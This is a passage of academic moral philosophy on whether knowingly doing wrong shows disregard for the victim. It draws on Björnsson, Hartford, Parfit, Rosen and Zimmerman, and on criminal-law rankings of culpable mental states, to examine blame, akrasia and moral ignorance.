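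In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) no longer sees any point in arguing that blame really is a change in one's relationship with the wrongdoer. He now thinks blame can involve many different reactions and that we should ask separately what makes each appropriate. But the first step takes from him only the distinction between what an act means and whether it is permissible, which one can keep while giving up his old definition of blame.

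### Björnsson on regard as responsiveness

If Joan can agonise over Jack and still fail to give him due regard, then regard can't be a matter of feeling alone. In *Due Regard*, Björnsson (2022) considers several accounts of regard. It can't just be the principle a person acts on, because some people fail others by never forming an intention about them. It can't be an emotional disposition, because people can avoid blame without having warm feelings. And bad regard can't be explained as whatever makes its victims feel slighted, because some victims are used to bad treatment and some wrongs have no victim.

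In *Explaining away epistemic skepticism about culpability*, Björnsson treats regard as responsiveness. On this view, caring about something means being disposed to pay particular attention to information relevant to promoting it, or to not getting in its way, and to let that information guide what one does. In this sense, a nurse who dislikes a patient but notices that he is in pain and comes promptly has due regard for him, while a visitor who weeps at his bedside but ignores his request for water lacks it.

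Björnsson illustrates the view with versions of a story about Vera, who opens a museum door and smashes a vase that a cleaner has left outside it. In one version she has seen the vase's reflection, suspects it may be behind the door, and knows she should look first or use the other exit. She doesn't want to take the time, so she hopes for the best. She has nothing against the museum and would rather the vase survived. Björnsson thinks we can plausibly blame her because she cared too little about the risk to let it change what she did.

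In a second version, Vera thinks that if the museum leaves vases behind doors, she is entitled to take the risk. Björnsson thinks this belief doesn't show that she cares enough, since she may hold it because it suits her. In a third version, she sees the reflection and admires the vase, but fails to connect what she saw with the door in front of her. This seems to be a failure of thought, not of concern, so he doesn't think she is morally to blame for the damage, though she might well be annoyed with herself.

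Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give a rival account based on desire. They think that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the sense relevant to learning, and that people are to blame for an act when too weak a desire for the good makes sense of it. Björnsson objects that someone can be appalled at having given another person's interests too little weight. Being appalled shows a strong desire to have done better, but she blames herself for not responding to the reasons in front of her. The two accounts will often give the same verdict, and they certainly do for the indifferent Potter. Their verdicts are more likely to differ for people who care and do wrong anyway.

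Björnsson adds that the weight we owe people is comparative and that we owe it over time. If a father keeps missing his younger daughter's concerts to attend her sister's, going to the younger daughter's next concert becomes more important. So it is risky to infer disregard from a single choice, which might be part of a pattern in which everyone gets their due. But this doesn't help Potter, because he couldn't make up for sending George to prison by treating him better later.

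### Disregard of persons and disregard of morality

So far, the disregard has been for George, Jack or whoever else stood to lose. But the indifferent Potter also knows that keeping the money is *wrong*, so one might instead think that he disregards morality. These two readings of the first step correspond to the two senses of "knowingly". Johansson Werkmäster (2023), in *Aspects of Blame*, illustrates the contrast with two views of blameworthiness, both of which require control over the act. On the "witting wrongdoing view", people are blameworthy for an act if they also consciously believed that it was wrong. On one version of the "wrong-making view", which she defends, they must instead have been aware of the facts that together made it wrong.

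Arpaly's work fits the second view, since she explains blame by a lack of concern for what is morally important, not by a person's beliefs about right and wrong. Julia Markovits has defended the related idea that an act deserves praise, or has moral worth, when the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this approach, Potter commits an offence against George by discounting what will happen to him.

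Michael Zimmerman's view fits the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he thinks people incur blame by deciding to do what is wrong, and the consequences of the act, even those they foresaw, don't make them more blameworthy. If so, once Potter has decided to do wrong, George's ruin doesn't make Potter more blameworthy. On this view, we can naturally describe Potter's fault as a refusal to accept morality's authority over him.

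These readings are easy to confuse because most knowing wrongdoers seem to show disregard in both senses. Björnsson lists several people who fail to help someone in need. The first knows that she is uniquely placed to help with almost no sacrifice, knows that it would be wrong not to, and does nothing because she cares little "about the plight of others or about morality". On his account, it makes no difference to whether she is blameworthy which of these she cares little about, but indifference to others and indifference to morality are quite different faults.

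The next person on his list also knows that she is the only one who can help, and she also cares little about the person in trouble. But she sincerely accepts an egoistic morality on which a small benefit to herself justifies walking away. She disregards the person in need without defying anything she takes morality to require. The convinced Potter is like her.

The separation also works the other way. Scanlon lists some things commonly called moral faults that don't fall under what we owe to each other, and one of them is not caring about developing one's talents. Suppose that a gifted pianist lets her talent go to waste while believing that this is wrong, and suppose that she is right. She has no excuse, but no one else had a claim on her playing. She knowingly does wrong and may show disregard for morality, yet she hasn't shown disregard for others. (Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave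 escape while thinking it wrong, separates the two more sharply still, though he does no wrong.)

The pianist is a counterexample to the first step as stated, if there really are wrongs of this kind. We could avoid it by letting "disregard" include disregard for morality, but the second step depends on disregard for people. George resents how Potter treated *him*, and the reactive attitudes that Strawson used to explain blame are also responses to how people are treated. If "disregard" meant defying morality in the first step and discounting people in the second, the argument would be invalid. It seems better to restrict the first step to wrongs *against* someone, acts that are wrong because of what the agent owed to that person. This still covers theft, most lies, and nearly everything else that people resent.

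### How much one choice reveals

An illustration with invented numbers makes it easier to see what an observer can infer from a wrong of this kind. Suppose that an act will bring the agent a gain of *g* and cost someone else a loss of *h*, measured on the same scale. The agent multiplies the other person's loss by a weight *w* and acts if

*g* > *w* × *h*.

Suppose the loss is owed a weight of 1, so that the act is wrong if the loss (*h*) is greater than the gain (*g*). We can't observe the weight the agent actually gives the loss (*w*), but if the agent acts, *w* must be less than *g*/*h*.

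| Gain to the agent (*g*) | Loss to the other person (*h*) | What we can infer if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | *w* is below 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | *w* is below 0.2 |
| −1 | 10 | *w* is below −0.1 |

In the illustration, the first step is true. If the act is wrong, *g* is less than *h*, so anyone who does it has a weight below 1. The step holds even if morality allows people to favour themselves somewhat. If the weight owed were only 0.5, a gain of 9 would make the act permissible, but anyone who acted for a gain of 2 would still be giving less weight than they owed.

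But one choice sets only an upper limit on the weight the agent gives the other person. A man who acts for a gain of 9 may give the other person almost as much weight as he owes, or none. The limit also doesn't distinguish between three kinds of disregard. Someone with a weight between 0 and 1 gives the other person too little weight, as Joan does when she lets Jack drown. Someone with a weight of 0 is indifferent, and someone with a negative weight has ill will, because the other person's loss counts in favour of the act. All three might act for a gain of 2. The choice by itself reveals ill will only when the agent gives something up to do the harm, as in the last row.

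Potter gains by keeping the money, so we can't tell from the theft alone whether he hates George. Talbert also points out that Potter hopes for George's ruin and treats it as a reason to act. But Potter may want George ruined only because Bedford Falls will then be easier to exploit. In that case, the profit belongs in *g*, and the weight he gives George's welfare as such could be 0.

Watching what someone does on several occasions might give us a better estimate of how much weight he gives another person's loss. If a man acts for a gain of 2 but holds back for a gain of 1, and the other person would lose 10 each time, he seems to give that loss a weight between 0.1 and 0.2. But he may have held back out of respect for a rule, without giving the other person any weight at all. The weight he gives may also change from one day to the next. Björnsson, who remarks in his notes that there are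 "No careometers!", allows that generally caring people can fail to be responsive enough on a particular occasion.

On his theory, though, we may not need an exact measure to decide how much to blame someone for an act. He holds that the degree of blame depends on how bad the outcome is and on how large a shortfall in caring we need to explain the act, not on the agent's actual shortfall. He compares this to mathematics, where two students from whom we can expect the same ability deserve equal credit for solving the same problem, even if one could have solved a much harder one. If this is right, two men who each act for a gain of 9 and cause the same loss are equally to blame for it, even if one has a weight of 0.85 and the other, who is worse, has a weight of 0, because the same shortfall is enough to explain both acts. The theory also implies, plausibly, that a partial justification reduces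 blame, because the better someone's reason for acting, the smaller the shortfall needed to explain the act.

These inferences all depend on what the agent believes. If a man thinks the loss will be 1 when it will really be 10, he could give that loss full weight and still act for a gain of 2. This is why the first step needs the word "knowingly". Observers can also be wrong about the gain. They may put a thief's gain at 2 and think him greedy, when he thinks he will lose his home without the money and would put the gain at 9.

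If a wrongdoer thinks his act is wrong because the other person's loss outweighs his gain, he acts even though he believes *g* is less than *h*. We can then conclude that his weight is below 1 without knowing either figure. This seems to me the best reason to think that knowingly doing wrong shows disregard for the victim. It doesn't apply to the convinced Potter, who thinks George has no right to complain. It also doesn't apply to someone who thinks the act wrong only because a rule forbids it, since we can't infer from that belief how he compares the victim's loss with his own gain.

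One reason to treat disregard as comparative, as Björnsson does, is that a selfish man may give others' losses their full weight and go wrong only by inflating his own gains. This doesn't excuse him. If he multiplies his gains by five, he will make the same choices as a man who divides everyone else's losses by five, and his victims can fairly complain that he gives their interests a fifth of the weight he gives his own.

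The assumption that agents act on their weights is harder to defend. Suppose that a man would gain 2 by keeping the money, while George would lose 10. He gives George's loss its full weight and so prefers to return the money, but he gives in to temptation and keeps it. An observer who applied the formula would wrongly conclude that he gave George's loss a weight below 0.2. The reluctant Potter could say that this happened to him.

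## Wrongdoers who know and still care

If the reluctant Potter really cares about George but does wrong anyway, that casts doubt on the first step of the two-step argument, from knowing wrongdoing to disregard. A counterexample would be a person who knowingly does wrong without an excuse and still gives everyone involved their full due. It isn't enough that the wrongdoer feels terrible or that someone else is worse.

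### Hartford's three pairs

Hartford (2020), in *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness*, describes three people who act against their own better judgement, and pairs each with someone who does the same thing but sees nothing wrong with it. She argues against the view that all blame must trace back to akratic wrongdoing. But her cases also bear on whether knowingly doing wrong shows disregard, because her akratic wrongdoers plainly care about what they are doing.

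Hartford adapts the character of Cyrus from a memoir by the poet Cyrus Console. Cyrus is ahead of the moral opinion of his time. He thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer and die for the small pleasure of eating them, and Hartford asks us to assume that he is right. He has tried several times to become vegan and has managed to stay vegetarian for longer. One Sunday at his aunt's house, he gives in and serves himself some of her beef bourguignon. Maxine has heard the same arguments as Cyrus but finds them silly because she is unconsciously reluctant to change her habits. When she serves herself the same dish, she worries only about the carbohydrates in the potatoes.

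Hartford thinks there is a strong case that Cyrus is *less* blameworthy than Maxine. She borrows Holly Smith's idea that blame depends on how much of someone's "full moral personality" an act represents. Much of Cyrus's personality is opposed to the meal, while Maxine's helps keep her from noticing a problem. As Hartford continues the story, Cyrus gets used to eating meat, tells himself that one diner makes no difference, and ignores the good replies to this. He seems to become more blameworthy as he does this. On the view Hartford is attacking, though, he becomes blameless once he convinces himself.

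Someone might object that the "others" in the first step do not include animals. Hartford says we could replace the example with one about duties to the very poor or to future people.

In the second pair, two married men are each flirting with someone at a conference, and neither has mentioned his wife. Jay thinks his "little dalliances" are harmless and that his wife has brought them on herself by not paying him enough attention. Ray thinks that he is betraying his wife and that the faults in their marriage don't justify it. Hartford points out that Ray's wife could take some comfort in his guilt, while Jay's wife could hardly take comfort in his belief that she deserved it.

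The third pair are seniors at a boys' boarding school where the older pupils "initiate" the new ones by beating and humiliating them. One senior thinks the practice is barbaric, but he has got by at the school without drawing attention to himself, and he knows that the others will mock him if he refuses. He joins in and feels like a coward. The other senior has looked forward to it all year and believes it will make men of the new boys. Hartford doesn't think we are more entitled to blame the senior who knew better.

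These comparisons can't refute the first step. Hartford doesn't claim that her akratic wrongdoers are blameless, and she explicitly denies that Ray is. Her argument requires only that they are no *more* blameworthy than the people she pairs them with. Ray could be less blameworthy than Jay and still have shown his wife too little regard.

The cases do undermine the natural thought that knowing an act is wrong always makes doing it worse. Hartford accepts that it does for a Potter who realises that his business practices are ruthless and doesn't care, because his knowledge compounds his indifference. But Ray knows he is doing wrong partly because he is alert to what he owes his wife, so his knowledge comes in part from his regard for her.

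Michael Zimmerman can resist even this by separating blameworthiness from other kinds of moral assessment. He can say that Ray is the more admirable husband and Jay the more reprehensible one, although only Ray is to blame. Hartford replies that Jay's wife would be entitled to blame Jay at least as much as Ray's wife would be entitled to blame Ray. This seems right about Jay. It is harder to tell whether feeling guilty makes Ray less to blame for what he did that evening or only makes us like him better.

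### Caring, but not enough

The obvious reply in defence of the first step is that regard can be real but insufficient. In an example from *Too Objective for Culpability?* (Sarch 2023), Jane commits a theft with great anguish. She gives the reasons against it the weight of 10 they deserve, but she gives the reasons in favour 10.1 when they deserve only 1, so she narrowly goes through with it. Her reluctance is sincere, but she still overweights what she stands to gain by 9.1.

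If the reluctant Potter is like Jane, he is not a counterexample, because he gives his wish to be rid of the Baileys far too much weight relative to George's ruin.

But Jane misjudges the balance of reasons and acts on that judgement, so she is not weak-willed. Cyrus, by contrast, acts against his own correct judgement. If regard is a matter of judgement, there is nothing wrong with his regard for animals, and he may be a true counterexample.

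One response is to treat weakness of will as itself a failure of concern. Sarch explains in a note that by the "weight" people attach to a reason he means how strongly it moves them, not what they would say if asked. Björnsson's account of regard as responsiveness has a similar implication, since it requires people to act on what they know. On either view, Cyrus gave the animals too little weight when he picked up the serving spoon, whatever he believed.

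If this reply counts every failure to act on someone's interests as too little regard for them, it makes the first step true by definition, and we learn nothing about wrongdoers from it. Counting failures this way also has odd results when people harm themselves. A man who keeps putting off a medical check-up may want very much to live, and we wouldn't normally conclude that he thinks little of his own life. If his lapses are compatible with full concern for himself, Cyrus's may be compatible with full concern for animals.

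How hard it would have been to do better can indicate how much a wrongdoer cared. Ray could have mentioned his wife in a single sentence. Since so little effort would have been enough, it is reasonable to infer that his concern for her was too weak, and not just that his self-control failed. Cyrus has given up food he loves for long periods, which is evidence that he cares enough to make sacrifices. A defender of the first step could answer that concern includes guarding against one's own weakness, and that Cyrus could have asked his aunt to cook something else. That narrows the exception but probably doesn't remove it, because some people take reasonable precautions, keep their judgement intact, and give in anyway.

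So the first step seems true of Ray but doubtful for a few people like Cyrus. We could defend it by counting their failure of self-control as an excuse, but only if they could not resist. If they could have resisted, then giving in to temptation is no excuse, as Sliwa and Isserow hold, and the first step needs an exception.

A different reply is that the reluctant schoolboy has an excuse, so the first step doesn't apply to him. Hartford notes that Gideon Rosen himself came to explain duress by quality of will. In a 2014 paper, Rosen argued that people who do something awful under threat of death may be blameless, even if they choose it with a clear head, because the act doesn't express an insufficiently good will. But Hartford deliberately made the pressure on the schoolboy modest. The boy can reasonably be expected to put up with mockery, so he has at most a partial excuse.

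We can use Sarch's treatment of duress to see what a partial excuse would do. In his example, a gang threatens to kidnap and hurt Alina's daughter unless Alina steals enriched uranium from the laboratory where she works. Sarch supposes that a perfectly law-abiding citizen in her position would give the reasons for the theft a weight of 20 and the reasons against it 50. The smallest error that would lead such a citizen to steal is therefore 30.1, which would raise the 20 to 50.1. But he thinks we should measure people under duress against a person of reasonable firmness, who would feel the threat more strongly and give the reasons for the theft a weight of 55. That person would steal too, so Alina's theft does not manifest insufficient regard.

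Suppose the same 20 and 50 apply to the initiation, and a boy of reasonable firmness would give the reasons for joining in a weight of 40. That boy would refuse, so the reluctant boy has no full excuse. But the smallest error that would explain his joining in shrinks from 30.1 to 10.1. On these invented numbers, the pressure accounts for about two thirds of what would otherwise look like disregard for the new boys, and the remaining third is disregard. The first step still holds for the reluctant boy, but it supports much less blame than we might have thought.

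### Parfit's Clare

Derek Parfit describes a more unusual kind of knowing wrongdoer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. As a consequentialist, she believes she ought to do whatever has the best results, which here means helping the stranger. Because she loves her child, she helps the child instead.

Clare also believes that it would be wrong to make herself love her child less. Strong parental love sometimes leads parents to choose the worse result, but it does so much good that a world with less of it would be worse. Parfit calls Clare's act blameless wrongdoing because she acts wrongly, but from a motive that it would be wrong for her to lose.

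If he is right, the conclusion of the two-step argument is false, so one of the steps must be false too. The first step seems to hold. On Clare's own theory, the stranger's interests matter as much as her child's, and she has given them less weight than that. So she has shown disregard, even though she acted out of love. The second step fails, because she shows disregard but isn't blameworthy.

We could save the second step by saying that Clare's love is an excuse. Goodrich's theory gives this some independent support. It requires an excuse to involve a motive with morally acceptable content, and a parent's love meets that requirement. But Clare is under no threat, knows all the facts, and controls what she does. If we call her love an excuse only because we have already decided that she is blameless, we are again defining excuses by their effect on blame.

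One could also doubt that Clare's motive protects her from blame for the act. Even if it would be wrong for her to stop loving her child, she might be blameworthy for not helping the stranger *this time*, since she could help and still love her child. Her defender can answer that a parent whose love always gave way to a stranger's greater need wouldn't love her child in the way that does so much good. This is fair about parents in general, but less convincing if Clare is choosing between giving her child a toy and restoring the stranger's sight.

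Many people will deny that Clare does anything wrong. If parents may give their own children extra weight, Clare owed the stranger less than equal weight and may have given everything she owed. The example is therefore most troubling for people who combine a very demanding theory of right and wrong with the two-step argument. The example doesn't help Potter in any case. He could lose his wish to ruin a competitor without doing anything wrong, and losing it would benefit Bedford Falls.

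### Huckleberry Finn and Pam

Some people act against their consciences and do the right thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he believes he is stealing from Miss Watson, Jim's owner. Huck decides to turn Jim in but can't do it when he gets the chance, and he attributes this to weakness. Nomy Arpaly made the case prominent in the debate about blame. Most readers think Huck deserves no blame for helping Jim and perhaps deserves praise.

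Since people interpret Huck's state of mind differently, Johansson Werkmäster gives a clearer case. Pam is filming a documentary about refugee camps on the Greek island of Samos. A ten-year-old orphan asks her to hide him in her car and take him home to Stockholm. She knows the camp is dangerous for him because traffickers look for boys there, and that she could easily smuggle him out. She also believes that this would be illegal and that it is wrong to break the law. She takes him, and throughout the journey she thinks she is doing wrong.

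Neither Huck nor Pam does wrong, so neither is a counterexample to a claim about wrongdoers. But their cases count against one argument for the first step, namely that people show disregard whenever they override what they take to be a moral claim. Huck overrides a claim he thinks Miss Watson has on him, but she has no claim to own Jim, so Huck gives her no less than he owes her. Whether an agent disregards another person depends on whether the agent gives that person less weight than the person deserves, not less than the agent believes is right.

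Zimmerman, who ties blame to whether people believe they are doing wrong, accepts that Huck and Pam are blameworthy, though he adds that we can admire Huck's courage. As Hartford notes, Arpaly has pointed out that others who think blame requires a belief in wrongdoing can avoid this verdict by also requiring the act to be wrong.

Johansson Werkmäster suggests a compromise in a note. There might be a moral principle against doing what one believes to be wrong, in which case we would have some reason to blame Pam, though not enough to make her blameworthy overall. Such a principle wouldn't help the two-step argument, because Pam's fault would be her attitude to morality, and the boy in her car has no reason to resent that.

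Huck's struggle differs from the reluctant Potter's in more than the truth of their moral beliefs. Huck finally acts out of loyalty to Jim, and Pam acts because a child needs safety, whereas the reluctant Potter acts against his conscience because he wants to put the Baileys out of business. This answers a critic who might find it strange that the two men could go through the same inner struggle and that only Potter would show disregard, just because his moral beliefs are true.

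### How criminal law ranks guilty minds

Criminal courts also have to compare people who know what they are doing with people who don't care, because a defendant's sentence can depend on the comparison. Many American states follow the Model Penal Code, a model statute published by the American Law Institute in 1962, which ranks four mental states from most to least culpable. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons, 2014) summarises the definitions. The third column applies them to a fast cyclist on a path shared with pedestrians.

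| Mental state | Definition | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aims to cause the harm | Steers at a pedestrian |
| Knowledge | Believes the harm is certain or very likely | Keeps going, sure that he will hit someone |
| Recklessness | Believes there is a substantial risk of harm | Keeps going, aware that he may well hit someone |
| Negligence | Should be aware of a substantial risk | Is daydreaming and hasn't noticed anyone |

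Punishments for homicide differ greatly. According to Antill's *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, the US federal sentencing guidelines start at life for first-degree murder, 235 to 293 months for second-degree murder, 27 to 33 months for reckless involuntary manslaughter and 10 to 16 months for negligent involuntary manslaughter.

The usual defence of the ranking resembles the earlier example of weighing one's own gain against someone else's loss. Someone who knowingly or recklessly causes harm gives the victim too little weight, and at worst none. Someone who aims at the harm seems to give the victim negative weight, because the harm counts in favour of the act. If so, causing harm on purpose always involves the greatest disregard.

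Antill objects that this is true only of people who want the harm for its own sake. Someone who intends a harm as a means to something else can still count it heavily against the plan. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect often depends on the circumstances, not on how much the person cares about the victim.

Ordinary people seem to follow only part of the ranking. Simons describes a 2011 study by Francis Shen and colleagues, who asked people to sort concrete scenarios into the Code's categories and to say how much punishment each deserved. The participants reliably distinguished purposeful from knowing harm, reckless from negligent harm, and negligent from blameless harm, but they couldn't reliably distinguish knowing from reckless harm.

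This has at least two possible explanations. Antill reports that the researchers suggested jurors might have misunderstood the categories. Simons and Antill both suspect that people don't accept the moral reasoning behind them. Simons thinks people may not see why it should be decisive that a wrongdoer believed the risk was higher. The sorting results can't show which explanation is right, because people who misunderstand a distinction may give the same answers as people who reject it. At the time of writing, Simons was working with several of the researchers on follow-up experiments, partly to find out why participants had trouble and partly to see how people react to indifference.

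Hartford mentions several experiments in which people judged someone who chose not to find out whether an act was wrong less harshly than someone who did the same wrong knowingly, which suggests that most people think knowledge matters. Many courts are stricter. Simons explains that they count a defendant as knowing that he is carrying drugs if he suspected it and deliberately avoided an easy check.

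### Reluctant killers and callous risk-takers

Simons mainly objects that the ranking, apart from purpose, depends on what people believed or should have believed and leaves out how much they cared. One manufacturer might study the safety of a design and wrongly decide that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks, while another skips the research to get the product out quickly. The second is more culpable, even though the first knows more about the danger.

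In his more extreme example, a torturer realises that he is endangering his victim's life but wants to keep the victim alive so that he can go on enjoying himself. The victim dies. The torturer neither aimed at the death nor thought it practically certain, so under the simple ranking he is guilty only of reckless manslaughter. American law avoids this result by treating reckless killings as murder if they show "extreme indifference" to human life.

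Simons also discusses a pair of arsonists invented by Claire Finkelstein. One woman burns down her house to kill the person sleeping inside and collect his life insurance. The other burns down her house only for the insurance on the house. She knows that a man asleep inside will certainly die if she sets the fire now, and that he would leave within the hour, but she doesn't want to wait. The first killer acts with purpose and the second merely with knowledge, yet the second seems worse because she would rather let someone die than wait an hour.

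Simons doesn't think this overturns the whole ranking, and he still thinks purpose is worse than knowledge when all else is equal. He also warns against treating indifference as only a low weight on someone's life, since the torturer wants his victim to live yet is highly culpable. But this doesn't show that weights are the wrong way to think about disregard, because a victim has interests besides staying alive, and the torturer gives his victim's *pain* a negative weight.

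Antill extends the point about indifference by comparing reluctant people who kill on purpose with callous people who kill through recklessness or negligence. For the first group, he draws on a 1989 study by Angela Browne and Kirk Williams of killings by women. More than half of the victims were intimate partners, and between 75 and 93 per cent of the women in those cases reported that the victim had abused them physically or psychologically. Many saw the killing as their only way out. For the second group, his main example is Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd in 2020 by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes. Chauvin said he was only trying to help with an arrest, but he could have made the arrest without putting Floyd's life at risk.

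An adapted version of the earlier weighing formula shows why purpose may be a poor guide to disregard. If the harm has only a probability *p*, someone who acts for a gain of *g* must give the victim's loss (*h*) a weight (*w*) of less than

*g* / (*p* × *h*).

Suppose the loss of a life counts as 10,000, and a person gives his own interests a weight of 1. Someone who does what is certain to kill another person to avoid a loss of 1,000 must be giving the victim's life a weight below 0.1. Someone who takes a 1 per cent risk of killing another person to avoid a loss of 1 must be giving that person's life a weight below 0.01. The reckless person's upper limit is a tenth of the killer's, although he doesn't intend to kill anyone and probably won't.

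These are only upper limits, and the woman who kills on purpose might also give her victim no weight. Defenders of the ranking also argue that a person who needs the victim dead will try again if the victim escapes, while a reckless person will be relieved or won't care. The purposeful person would even climb a fence to reach the victim, where the reckless person would just go another way.

Antill answers by imagining that, instead of a fence, we provide a harmless but less convenient way to reach the same goal. The reluctant killer will take it despite the inconvenience, because she never wanted anyone to die. The callous person will carry on as before, because he never saw the victim's death as a reason against acting. Antill calls the readiness to look for and take such alternatives an *avoidance commitment*. He points out that many of the women who killed abusive partners had first gone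 to the police, social workers, relatives or shelters.

We can also set a lower limit on *w*. If someone would accept hardship of size *c* to spare the victim, and would do so for the victim's sake, *w* must be at least *c*/*h*. A woman who would accept hardship of size 500 to avoid killing gives the life a weight of at least 0.05, and the upper limit puts it at no more than 0.1. The size of *c* matters because almost anyone who kills for money would prefer to get the same money without killing. The motive matters too, because someone who spares the victim only from fear of prison may not care about the victim at all.

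On these numbers, even the reluctant killer gives her victim's life far less than its full weight, and Antill grants that such people need not be blameless. So his argument counts against the ranking but not the first step. He wants legislatures to supplement or even replace the four mental states with a test of what defendants would have done if they had been given another option. He thinks jurors could apply this test at least as well as the present one. That may be optimistic when there is no record that the defendant had earlier tried to avoid the harm, since any defendant can say he would have taken another way out.

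Sarch's theory is much less lenient toward reluctant wrongdoers. Like Björnsson, he measures culpability by the smallest error needed to explain the act, and he thinks the act *manifests* only that much disregard. He compares this with a view that counts all the ill will behind the act. Suppose a thief steals a car because he hates its owner and has no other way to harm him.

| | Reasons for | Reasons against | Total error | Error the theft manifests |
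|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding citizen | 1 | 10 | 0 | None: does not steal |
| Jane, the anguished thief | 10.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The hateful thief | 20 | 2 | 27 | 9.1 |

Under Sarch's theory, Jane and the hateful thief are equally culpable in criminal law. He thinks the law should assume we are the least bad person who could have done what we did, and should largely leave our motives for sentencing. This assumption benefits the hateful thief a great deal but doesn't benefit Jane, because she is already as good as a thief in her situation can be.

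Simons would also give no credit in criminal law for a kind feeling that makes no difference to what someone does. If a driver hopes he won't hit anyone but drives just as dangerously as he would have without that hope, the hope shouldn't reduce his punishment. Avoidance commitments are different, because they affect what people choose when they have an alternative. Simons thinks moral blame has a wider scope than punishment, and that we can blame people for vicious attitudes that never affect their conduct. If that is right, we might also blame Ray a little less because he felt guilty, even if his guilt didn't shorten the flirtation.

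The reluctant Potter hates what he is doing to George, but that alone doesn't show how much weight he gives George's ruin. We would learn more from knowing what he would have given up to avoid it. If he had first offered the Baileys a generous price for their business and kept the $8,000 only when they refused, he would have shown them some regard, though still much less than he owed them. If he would have kept the money even if the Baileys had been willing to sell for a fair price, his reluctance made no difference to George.

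## Whether blame requires knowing that the act is wrong

The convinced Potter isn't reluctant, since he thinks it's permissible to keep the $8,000. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman would excuse him unless his belief resulted from something he once did knowing it was wrong. On the two-step argument, knowing wrongdoing is enough for blame, but Rosen and Zimmerman think that all blame must also trace back to knowing wrongdoing.

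### Rosen's regress

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that people who do wrong from ignorance are blameworthy for it only if they are blameworthy for being ignorant. This seems right about most ignorance of fact. Rosen applies it to moral ignorance too, and it leads to a regress:

1. People who do wrong from ignorance are blameworthy for the act only if they are blameworthy for their ignorance.
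2. Nobody can choose beliefs at will, so people are blameworthy for their ignorance only if it results from something earlier that they were blameworthy for doing or failing to do.
3. If they didn't know that the earlier act was wrong, the first step applies to that act as well, and we have to look further back.
4. The chain can end only in an act that someone did in full knowledge of the facts, knowing that it was wrong and that, all things considered, they ought not to do it.
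5. So every blameworthy act is either akratic or the result of an earlier akratic act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies these steps to John, who mistakes a wall button for a light switch and starts the treadmill under Mary, breaking her arm. Suppose he threw away the operating booklet, unread, when the fitness centre hired him. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act" because it left him ignorant. If he knew that he ought to read the booklet and that he might miss something important by not reading it, the inquiry ends there, and he is blameworthy for Mary's broken arm. If he sincerely thought such booklets were a formality, we have to ask whether he was to blame for thinking so.

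Rosen's main example of moral ignorance is an ambitious capitalist who draws the line between aggressive and ruthless business practices in the wrong place. Perhaps he had a poor moral education, or perhaps the case is hard and he thought about it for a reasonable time but got the wrong answer. Rosen concludes that if the capitalist wasn't careless in reaching his view, his ignorance isn't his fault and it would be a mistake to blame him for what he does.

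Rosen's other example is Bill, who lies to his wife knowing that it's wrong. Rosen stipulates that Bill isn't at fault for thinking that morality doesn't generally settle what to do. In the passage Talbert quotes, Rosen imagines Bill's wife thinking "Poor Bill." Given what Bill believed about his reasons, lying was rational, so she can fault him for it only if she can fault him for the belief.

Bill's case shows that Rosen's requirement is very demanding, because even knowing that an act is wrong doesn't satisfy it. Like Bill, the indifferent Potter may not be akratic. If he isn't, and none of his past acts were akratic, Rosen's argument excuses him too, even though the two-step argument is meant to cover exactly his case.

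### Why Rosen thinks we can't be confident

Rosen concludes that we are almost never entitled to be confident that a particular person is blameworthy, not that nobody is. This doesn't make him a sceptic about morality. In notes for an early version of the argument, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), he explains that someone can doubt that people are responsible for their wrongs without doubting that much of what they do is wrong.

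We can rarely tell whether someone has acted akratically, that is, against his own judgement at the time. Imagine a man who resolves at breakfast to tell his wife the truth and lies to her at dinner. He may have lied while still judging that he shouldn't, or he may have persuaded himself during the meal that the truth would only upset her, and so acted on his judgement. Nobody else at the table could tell which had happened, and a year later he may not remember himself. If a wrongdoer didn't know that his act was wrong, we would have to find an akratic act somewhere in his past, perhaps decades ago, to blame him.

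FitzPatrick thinks we often have good grounds for attributing akrasia to ourselves and others. Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, grants that blame requires an akratic act but still rejects Rosen's conclusion. He argues that the conclusion depends, at best, on a much wider scepticism that would also cover our judgements about who deserves praise. These replies may restore some of our confidence about people like the man at dinner, but they don't address the regress argument. If that argument is sound, a great many wrongdoers are blameless because they never committed a relevant akratic act.

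### Zimmerman's demand for a conscious belief

Zimmerman published a similar argument in 1997. As Johansson Werkmäster states his view, someone is blameworthy for an act or omission if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The person had volitional control over it, meaning that it was up to them whether and when to do it.
2. The person did it while consciously believing that it was wrong.

Someone can also be indirectly blameworthy for the foreseen results of an act that meets both conditions. "Wrong" here means morally wrong overall, so the indifferent Potter can meet the second condition even if he thinks morality is a poor guide to life. Zimmerman's test is easier to meet than Rosen's in this respect.

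According to Zimmerman's regress argument, we are blameworthy for acting from ignorance only if we are blameworthy for the ignorance itself. Elinor Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, explains why the argument doesn't extend this condition to anger and every other state of mind we act from. A man who hits someone in anger can know at that moment that he ought not to, even if he couldn't help getting angry. But nobody can act from ignorance that an act is wrong while being aware that it is wrong, and Zimmerman thinks blame requires that awareness.

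Zimmerman also argues that the belief that the act is wrong must be conscious. Someone who isn't conscious of the belief can't intend to follow or defy it, and so doesn't act because of it or despite it. The belief then plays no part in the person's reasons for acting, and Zimmerman thinks that we incur blame only when it does play a part.

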